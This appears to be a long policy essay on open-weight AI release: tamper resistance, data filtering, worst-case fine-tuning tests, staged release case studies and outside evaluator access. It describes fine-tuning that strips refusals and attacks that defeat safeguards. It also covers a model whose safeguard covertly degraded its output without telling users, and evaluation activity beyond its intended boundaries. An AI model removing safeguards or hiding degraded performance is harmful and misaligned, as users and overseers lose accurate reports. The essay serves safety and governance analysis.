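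Newer tests of tamper-resistant training have also been discouraging. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that such attacks work against both TAR and SEAM, a later method that tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire on the attacker. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, and the defences added after initial training largely failed. Tamper-resistant training is still worth studying, but it does not yet justify publishing a dangerous model.

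### Withholding part of the model

A developer might prefer to train one model with every ability and publish it without the dangerous ones. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add a module for each sensitive subject, made of small blocks of weights spread throughout the model. On virology text, the virology module is active and training always updates it, but in their main experiment training updated the shared weights only half the time. On general text, training updates only the shared weights, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes active so that the model learns to work with or without it. Most of the virology knowledge ends up in the virology module, which the developer can delete before publishing the model.

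The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Deleting a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject from the training data. One training run could therefore produce a set of models that would take five runs with filtering. The results were similar in tests on models with up to 5 billion weights.

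Modules also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, a model without the relevant modules predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model did about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because the filter missed all the unlabelled data.

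The developer could publish the shared weights and offer the virology module only to vetted laboratories through an API. The public would gain a general model that nobody could withdraw, and the developer would still decide who could use the most sensitive abilities. If anyone leaked a module, the developer could not recall it.

An attacker could also teach the model the missing subject again. Roland and colleagues tested the model against fine-tuning on about half a million tokens and expect an attacker with more resources to recover part of the ability. Deleting a module has nearly the same effect as filtering, so the model could presumably still use hazardous documents that someone gave it. The researchers don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

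### Encryption and hardware keys

A developer could instead publish the weights in encrypted form and allow only approved chips to decrypt them. The key would stay in a protected part of the processor, which would use it only after checking that the computer was running approved software. Users could run the model on their own premises and keep their data private, but they could not copy the decrypted weights or fine-tune them without permission.

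Some data-centre chips, including Nvidia's H100, already have a protected mode designed to keep data and models private during use. Because this protection comes from hardware rather than from anything the model learned, it depends less on the model's size than filtering does. But customers normally use the mode to protect their own data in a guarded building. Here the possible attacker would own the machine and could spend months trying to break into it. A single success would let the attacker publish the readable weights.

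Encryption does not stop a user from supplying hazardous information either, unless the approved software also screens requests. Whoever controls the keys can refuse to issue or renew them, which restores much of the dependence that open weights are supposed to end. The arrangement is closer to renting a model that runs in the customer's building than to owning one. Splitting a model among participants so that none holds all the weights raises similar questions about who may take part.

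### Filtering and hacking ability

Filtering suits biology better than hacking. Much of the dangerous knowledge about viruses is in specialist papers, which a filter can recognise. A model finds a flaw in a program mostly by understanding how the program works, and it needs the same understanding to repair the flaw. Removing texts about attacks might keep it from learning some specialist techniques, but removing everything that teaches it to read code would make it useless to programmers. Rathi and Radford make the general point that text can give a model a dangerous ability without containing any obviously dangerous knowledge.

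Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity result seems to point the other way, but they measured how well the model predicted the text of academic papers on the subject, not whether it could break into a computer. They also say it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap substantially.

Supplied information is also a bigger problem here. Someone looking for flaws in a program will usually give the model the program, so the model gets much of what it needs at the time of use. Filtering would therefore do little to make Heron safer, because its main danger is that it helps hackers. Filtering would be more useful for a model that was poor at hacking but contained too much information about virology.

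### The gap to frontier scale

Most of the 2026 experiments used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, because researchers wanted to see how results change with size and training many models from scratch is expensive. Even the 6.9-billion-weight models from 2025 are about a sixtieth the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is no longer at the frontier.

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap in targeted skills between filtered and ordinary models widened as the models grew, which is encouraging. It is less clear whether filtering also becomes harder to undo. Relative to their original training, Rathi and Radford's larger language models needed less fine-tuning to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues' larger protein models needed more. Rathi and Radford also warn that filtering could help less in much larger models, which might learn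 a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses or from examples in a user's request.

The frontier companies could settle some of this, since several already filter their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had disclosed precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. A company could publish its test results without the hazardous text, giving outsiders evidence from models hundreds of times larger than those they can afford to train.

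### What to measure before calling a safeguard durable

Researchers have no agreed measure of a safeguard's durability. *TamperBench* criticizes studies for using different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and metrics. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about biological threats, and reported resistance to hundreds of millions of tokens. Glarou and Jaggi tested whether a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, and found that plain filtering failed after about 100,000 tokens. A developer could make a safeguard look strong or weak by choosing between these tests, though neither figure is wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists evaluation under realistic tampering as an open problem.

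A developer should start by training a comparison model that is identical except for the safeguard. Researchers have improved Evo 2 by fine-tuning it on the viral data its developers left out, but as Maiwald and colleagues note, nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. With a comparison model, the developer can keep attacking the safeguard until the missing ability returns, then report how much money, data and expertise that took. If this is too expensive for a very large model, the developer should train pairs of smaller models and say how far it is extrapolating.

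People who did not design the safeguard should choose the attacks used to test it, including kinds the developer never tried. They should report the most successful attack as well as the average, because the model copy it produces is the one others will want to download. Even then, a better attack might recover more of the blocked capability, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own tests. The developer should also repeat the tests after the kind of fine-tuning a legitimate customer would do.

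A test has to measure the ability in question. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. A hacking test should require the model to find and exploit flaws in an isolated system, since predicting text about security is a poor substitute. Testers should also give the model relevant documents and search tools, first on their own and then together with fine-tuning, because that combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. They should test neighbouring subjects too, because a safeguard against misuse of a pathogen could also make the model useless to doctors.

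The cost of removing a safeguard matters only in comparison with what an attacker could do otherwise. A safeguard that costs $80 to remove may be adequate if removing it gives an attacker little beyond what free models already offer. If removing it would restore a catastrophic ability, the developer should ignore the safeguard and decide whether to release the weights based on worst-case fine-tuning tests, which show what the model can do without it.

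## Testing a model and releasing its weights in stages

A worst-case test depends on which attackers the developer considers. An amateur with a downloaded model, a criminal group that can rent chips for a month, and a government laboratory could do different things with the same weights. The developer therefore has to start by naming the attackers and harms it is testing for. It can then set limits, test the model, compare the results with what people can already do, and decide who gets access and when. It should set the limits before testing, because a company that has already seen the scores can choose limits that its model passes.

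### Naming the threats and setting limits

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that many developers routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated or inconsistent when testing models, which makes their results hard to compare. Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers record each attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before they see a trial's data.

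The framework by Tse and colleagues is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. It describes four levels of attacker. Ordinary users rely on tricks and tools that other people have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine. Professional teams can retrain all of its weights and build software around it. The best-equipped attackers have about as much money, data and expertise as the developer. Publishing the weights makes them available to all four groups at once, and less skilled attackers can use models that more skilled ones have altered.

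To decide how much risk is too much, Tse and colleagues look at four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model and under what rules and oversight.
- **Threat source:** whoever or whatever might cause the harm, from a criminal to a careless modification.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do to make the harm possible, measured after a well-resourced attacker has fine-tuned it.
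- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for instance because companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences.

A release crosses the threshold when the model's capability, the threats and the environment together create more risk than society can absorb. The same capability may therefore be acceptable behind an API but not in published weights, or may become acceptable once defences improve.

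The framework has no formula for weighing the dimensions against each other, so a company that wants to publish can take an optimistic view of resilience. Resilience also differs from country to country, while released weights are available everywhere, so a cautious developer would consider the countries least able to cope.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the danger of a release by counting how many harmful requests the model refuses. This count doesn't measure how dangerous the model could be after an attacker modifies it. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it tested for this danger by fine-tuning the larger version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

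The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Most of the work used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. When they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, its refusals fell to almost zero and it kept its general abilities.

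For biology, they trained the model to search the web. They also gave it specialised questions and had it look for errors that another OpenAI model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

The altered model improved substantially in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. The researchers compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's own tests, the altered model scored one point above o3 on the unwritten knowledge needed for laboratory work, and below it on everything else. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. With web browsing, it did about as well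 as o3 on tests from the non-profit SecureBio, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model.

Training made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes a chain of steps, no model succeeded without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges only if it could try each one 367 times. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but making them against a live system would probably attract attention.

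OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model's weights. The study is much more informative than a count of refusals, although OpenAI was judging its own product, mostly with its own tests. Wallace and colleagues also list ways their attack could have been stronger, such as more training tasks, better tools, or further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. However, they did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstate how much gpt-oss added.

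Their reassuring result on hacking may not apply to later models. They blamed most of the failures on general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon. A model without those weaknesses might gain much more from the same training. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's data, training, tools or form of release.

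Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Matching the tests to the risk

Few developers of open-weight models adapt their tests to open release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that existing practices, designed mainly for closed models, miss risks particular to open ones. They judged 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation approaches. Only one family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

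*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that fine-tuning attacks take so much computing power that it is hard for testers to run them on thousands of models. If every developer had to repeat OpenAI's study, only rich companies could release weights, which would defeat one of the purposes of openness.

Tse and colleagues would test more capable models more thoroughly. A model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring after release. One that matches them would go through a standard set of tests, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. But a developer has to know roughly how capable a model is before choosing the tests, and a half-hearted first assessment will make it look weaker than it is. An outside tester could run a cheap screening test with a little fine-tuning,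 which would make it harder to underestimate the model.

### Comparing a model with what people can already do

A high score is alarming only if the model offers attackers something new. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. They set out six steps for estimating it. For emails that trick people into revealing their passwords, the steps would go like this:

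1. Describe who would send the emails and how.
2. Find out how much harm such emails do without open models.
3. List what already stops them, such as spam filters.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the emails more common or more successful.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show an increase in risk, but not that the six were wrong.

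They also assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They considered the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented, because someone could fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and share it with people who had no photo-editing skills.

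Their judgement about software flaws is now out of date because they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Estimates of marginal risk should be dated, since models and defences keep changing.

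A developer can also get the answer it wants by choosing what to compare its model with. A new open model may look harmless beside a stronger closed one, even though the closed model's owner can refuse requests and shut down accounts. The same model may look dangerous beside older open models, even though attackers can sometimes trick the closed model into helping them. Kapoor and colleagues allow both comparisons. A developer should publish both, since an attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards gains much more from a new open model than one who can.

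Thinking Machines' recent *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before publishing their weights. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. None of this revealed dangerous abilities beyond those of existing open models. The company considered this finding insufficient by itself, and also asked whether the models' handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make a harmful ability easier to use.

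A low marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method does not weigh risks against benefits, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### How small increases add up

If each developer compares its model with the latest ones available, the total risk can grow a great deal without anyone reporting a large increase. Suppose existing open models create a risk of 100 on an invented scale. Five more models are then released in turn, and each raises the risk by 10%, which its developer considers acceptable. The risk rises to 110, 121, 133, 146 and finally 161, a total increase of 61%, even though each developer truthfully reported a small one.

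Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. One way to do so is to fix a starting point and a ceiling. With a ceiling of 125 in the example, the first two models could be published, but the third would have to wait because it would raise the risk to 133.

Better defences could allow more releases under the same ceiling. If defenders removed 5% of the remaining risk after each release, the total risk after five releases would be about 125 instead of 161. This gives developers a reason to help defenders prepare, although real risks are much harder to measure than those in this example. One company's ceiling also does not bind the others, and the five models could easily come from five different companies.

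### Choosing how widely to open a model

After the tests and comparisons, Tse and colleagues put a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights with documentation and a way for people to report problems. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, so the developer opens access to the model in stages or only to selected people. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, society has to rely on other defences.

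The yellow zone is the hardest to manage. A company that hosts its own model can keep it in that zone indefinitely by checking customers' identities and filtering what they ask. Publishing the weights removes those precautions, so a developer should not publish a yellow-zone model until new evidence, better defences or time has moved it into the green zone.

Thinking Machines describes what each stage of access could contribute:

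| Who gets access | What they can do with it |
|---|---|
| Selected defenders, through an API | Find flaws in their systems and repair them before attackers have the model |
| Selected defenders, with fine-tuning on the developer's computers | Build tools that detect or block attacks |
| Approved safety researchers, with access to the weights | Study how the model fails and how dangerous it could become |
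| The public, through a monitored service | Use the model while the developer watches for misuse |
| Everyone, with published weights | Run and alter the model without permission |

Each stage also lets in more people who might misuse the model. Fine-tuning through an API is riskier than asking the model questions, but the company can still monitor it and revoke access. Thinking Machines says the stages need not end with published weights. It has yet to decide what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or what should stop the process.

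A developer could write down those conditions before the first stage begins. The company with the imaginary model Heron, which is good at hacking, might give the maintainers of widely used software access to it. The company could promise to keep the weights private until the maintainers had fixed 90% of the serious flaws they found with Heron and two outside teams had tried and failed to make it much better at hacking through fine-tuning. People could dispute the numbers, but outsiders could tell whether the company had kept its promise.

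### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February 2019 the company announced the model but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a version with 124 million weights immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

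OpenAI gave selected universities access to larger versions in the meantime. Researchers studied how convincing people found the models' text and whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the original, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

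Researchers had nine months to study the smaller versions, but that does not prove the delay prevented harm. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous enough to need it. The outside copy also showed that a developer has limited time if others can afford to reproduce its work.

### GLM-5.3 in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that its GLM-5.3 model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai would use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls, and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. It published the weights on 28 August.

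Z.ai's own model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives these scores, all of them company figures:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding software flaws (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench: developing attacks from flaws (average score) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed within six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

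GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good at finding flaws as the best closed models in the table, but considerably worse at turning them into attacks. It completed more than three times as many attacks as GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. A developer could call the marginal risk small or large depending on which comparison it chose.

Little independent evidence supports these numbers. KrASIA reports that an outside ranking put GLM-5.3 second, but for software engineering, not hacking. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, had found the older GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on a software test the models could not have seen in training. Public tests can overstate a model's ability, so Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3 need an outside check too.

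Z.ai reports in the model card that GLM-5.3's hacking ability developed faster than it expected, but according to Axios, the company had specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. All of the improvement came from further training on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so someone with enough money and skill might have made similar progress from GLM-5.2's public weights. A worst-case study is meant to investigate this possibility. The large improvement contrasts with what OpenAI found when it trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges a year earlier.

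Z.ai also opened a website listing flaws that its models had found in other people's software. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the total as 2,436. Axios reports that the company rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and that some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Security researchers normally keep the details of a flaw private until the maintainers have had time to repair it. The number of flaws still unrepaired on 28 August would therefore be a better measure of the delay's value than the total.

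The licence also adds a narrow control. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that the licence lets people use, change and sell the model much as a standard open-source licence would. But companies that sell access to AI models must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially if they and their affiliates have taken in more than $10 billion over twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. This requirement might make a large cloud company more careful, but it will not affect a small host below the limit or a criminal, who can ignore the licence.

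Hardware is a greater obstacle for most people. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights and takes up 1,508 gigabytes. KIberblick found that the smallest compressed version still takes up 217 gigabytes and loses a good deal of quality. It also found that a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could barely load a better version, which takes up 467 gigabytes. An organised criminal group could afford such a computer. On 6 September, Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads over the previous month, and other people had published 37 compressed and three fine-tuned versions. One person can download a model many times, so the download figure is not a count of users.

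Two weeks gave Z.ai enough time to run more tests, let its partners look for problems and warn some software maintainers, but probably not enough for the maintainers to repair hundreds of serious flaws and for everyone to install the repairs. Z.ai also could not add refusals that it could rely on after publication. It acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model.

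KIberblick observes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved. Z.ai had also announced the length of the delay before completing the tests. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai employees, present the release as an example of staged access, in which the weights came out only after safety evaluations were complete. The example would be more convincing if Z.ai had said beforehand which results would make it wait longer.

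### How much time defenders have

Defenders can start preparing for an open-weight model before its release if a closed model already has the same abilities. *Beyond the Binary* reports a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Zhang cites a later Epoch estimate of six months to a year, and Astral Codex Ten's figure is at the lower end of that range.

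The average lag between open and closed models can be misleading, because the lag differs from one ability to another. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 had caught up with the leading closed models at finding flaws but not at building attacks. Defenders need to know the lag for the ability that attackers would use against them. That lag may be much shorter than the lag for general intelligence.

Suppose selected defenders get a closed model as soon as it is ready. They take eight weeks to find the important flaws and another eight to write and test the repairs. If an equally capable open model appears after 26 weeks, everyone else has ten weeks to install those repairs, or twelve if the developer delays publishing the weights by two weeks. If the open model appears after only 13 weeks, the repairs will not be ready, and even with a two-week delay, the weights will come out a week before the repairs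 are finished.

These invented figures also depend on the right people having access. The maintainers of a small but widely used program may not be on the developer's list. Hospitals and small businesses often install repairs late, and once a repair is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. A company that delays releasing its weights should therefore spend the time helping maintainers and users, as Z.ai proposed when it offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

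A lag of a few months is far less useful in biology, where Amodei expects defences to take years. A developer would have to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of the weights, for instance by filtering the training data, or keep the weights private.

### If a rival publishes first

A developer that delays releasing its weights may achieve little if a competitor publishes a similar model the next day. The developer loses users and attention, and attackers download the competitor's model instead. *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Several strong open-weight models were already available in August 2026, and a developer that expects to be overtaken has a reason to hurry its release.

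The objection is convincing when the competing model has the same dangerous ability. Thinking Machines used this reasoning when it published Inkling, because models at least as strong in the dangerous areas were already available. The reasoning applied less well to GLM-5.3, since models with similar scores for general ability can differ in how useful they are to an attacker. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attacks in six hours on ExploitGym, compared with 70 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

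A delay can do some good even if a rival's release cuts it short. Any flaw that defenders repair during that time stays repaired in every system that has installed the update, whichever model an attacker uses. Losing some commercial advantage to a rival is also a smaller mistake than publishing a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

Delaying a release can also hurt defenders. After the July breach, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Had Z.ai withheld it, Hugging Face would have had one fewer tool. Giving a broad group of defenders early access reduces this harm, but it does not help those the developer leaves out.

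None of these replies solves the problem of companies racing to publish. If every company publishes because it expects another to do so, the least cautious one effectively determines when they all publish. A common rule on testing and release could prevent that, but it would have to cover developers in both the United States and China, and someone other than the competing companies would have to enforce it.

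## Giving independent researchers deep access to unreleased models

A developer can keep a model's weights private and still let outsiders find out what the model does and why. In this arrangement, called structured access, chosen people can use or study the model under certain conditions. In *Structured access* (2022), Shevlane suggested an online interface that would show approved researchers more of a model's workings than ordinary customers see, provided they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild it. The researchers could check the company's claims about a model before its release, but they would have no copy to run or sell.

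### What each level of access permits

Most outside evaluators have only black-box access, which lets them send a model requests and read its answers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this with deeper kinds of access and sets out the research that each permits.

| Access | What the researcher gets | What the researcher can do |
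|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers | Run standard tests and try to trick the model |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use those signals to find weaknesses faster |
| De facto white-box | Any experiment on the weights, but no way to copy them | Trace how the model reaches an answer, attack it using its internal calculations, and fine-tune it |
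| White-box | The weights themselves | Run the same experiments and copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Examine how the company built the model and choose tests it did not run |

Black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model accepts, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. They also cannot tell whether the model refused a harmful request or a separate filter blocked it, which matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

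Researchers who can see inside the model have better tools. Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and researchers can search them for the cause of a behaviour. Gradients show which small changes to the input would most affect the answer, so an attack program can work towards a successful trick instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model does not normally show, as OpenAI tried to do in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. Some checks also require the company's records. For example, if researchers find a test's questions in the training data, they know not to trust a high score on that test.

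In this comparison, a researcher with de facto white-box access can do everything that a researcher with the weights can do, except copy them. Researchers can therefore do nearly all their work on the developer's computers.

Deeper access is not always necessary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it carries less risk and shows how the system behaves in practice. A researcher needs only a chatbot's answers to study whether it gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English, but needs more access to study whether a model conceals an ability. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had, since readers cannot otherwise judge how much weight to give an audit that found no problems.

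### Letting researchers in while keeping the weights

NDIF, a shared research service, lets scientists experiment on large models remotely. A researcher uses a programming tool called NNsight to write an experiment, such as one that changes a model's activations halfway through an answer. NDIF runs the experiment on its own copy of the model and returns the results. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) acknowledges that the service does not reach closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but a company could run a similar interface for its own models.

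*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that the activations and gradients such an interface exposes could help someone reconstruct parts of a model, or even its weights. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting how many requests a researcher makes and how much detail the interface returns, but these limits rule out some experiments.

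Researchers can also work in a secure room at the company, on computers with no outside connection. In 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* called on-site work the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Anthropic and OpenAI have since had outside evaluators work on their premises. A secure room makes it hard to carry off files, but a visitor can still remember a training method. On-site work also favours people who can leave home for weeks.

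A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that its owner cannot look into, can let researchers test a model while they and the developer keep their material private from each other. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic put a model into the enclave and the institute put in a set of biology questions, and neither could see what the other had supplied. The enclave issued certificates proving that it had run only the code both had approved, and the evaluation took less than two hours. If an attacker broke the enclave's protection, both the model and the questions would be at risk. Approving all code in advance also makes it harder to follow up a surprising result.

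Logs of every request help a developer detect theft and trace who was responsible. They also show the developer what the researchers suspect, so it could quietly train away the behaviour they are testing. An outside body could hold the logs and open them only after an alarm, but it would then have to protect a valuable record of the model's weaknesses.

Finally, the company can limit and review what leaves the system. A limit on the amount of data protects the weights well. At 100 megabytes a day, for example, a researcher would need more than 40 years to copy GLM-5.3. The limit does little to protect ideas, because a valuable training method may fit on one page. Protecting ideas requires a person to read the results, which is slow and fallible. The company could give this job to what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a clean team, staff who are allowed to see confidential information but take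 no part in competitive decisions.

Outside testing can also go wrong without any theft. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two testing partners had found model activity beyond the intended boundaries of their cyber evaluations. Attackers also target evaluators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, said that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. If a laboratory tests a developer's model on its own systems, the developer has to trust the laboratory's security as well.

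### Access on the developer's terms

These safeguards do not weaken developers' control over who gets access, what they may study and when access ends. Asawa and Gonzalez contrast this with medicine, where companies develop drugs but regulators, advisory bodies and outside researchers help evaluate the drugs.

Social media researchers have learned how easily a company can withdraw access. According to *The Accountability Paradox* (2025), Twitter opened a programme for academics in 2021 and ended it in 2023, leaving them with the standard paid service. A three-year study begun in 2021 would have had to find more money or stop. TikTok asked applicants for more documentation than a journal normally requires. The paper also found eligibility rules that favoured people at established institutions and could exclude civil-society groups. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises a similar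 concern about AI, where programmes have no standard protocols and could entrench the advantages of well-placed universities.

A company can also change what researchers see without ending their access. In June 2026 Anthropic was criticised for a safeguard in its model Claude Fable 5. According to the blogger mkotlikov's description of the model's documentation in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the safeguard made Fable 5 less effective at frontier model development, such as designing AI chips or the systems for training large models, without letting users know when this happened. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the covert approach "shockingly hostile", and that Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

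Anthropic told Fortune (2026) on 10 June that it would keep the restriction but stop hiding it. Flagged requests would now visibly go to another model, Opus 4.8, and API users would get a reason for each refusal. The company justified the restriction by citing national security and its ban on using its models to build competing AI systems. Critics described the targets as people training rival models, but the statement refers to "frontier LLM development", which some academics also study.

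A hidden reduction in quality is worse for a researcher than a refusal. Someone measuring whether Fable 5 could speed up AI research might have concluded that it was bad at the work, not knowing that Anthropic had deliberately weakened it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make". A company has a fair claim to set terms for its customers, but that claim is much weaker when the terms affect what independent researchers can discover about its product.

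### What the companies opened in 2026

The restricted cyber programmes give outsiders a capable model mainly so that they can repair software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing does this for chosen organisations, as Z.ai did for its security partners before publishing GLM-5.3. Participants learn a lot about flaws in their own code, but their role is not to examine how the model was trained or whether the company follows its own safety rules.

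Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company to answer such questions. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to taking them in, with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

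The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the evaluation and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) also lists independence among the things evaluators need.

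The same post announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements, using terms from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some of Apollo's terms come from quotations in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

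| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning; selected safety tests |
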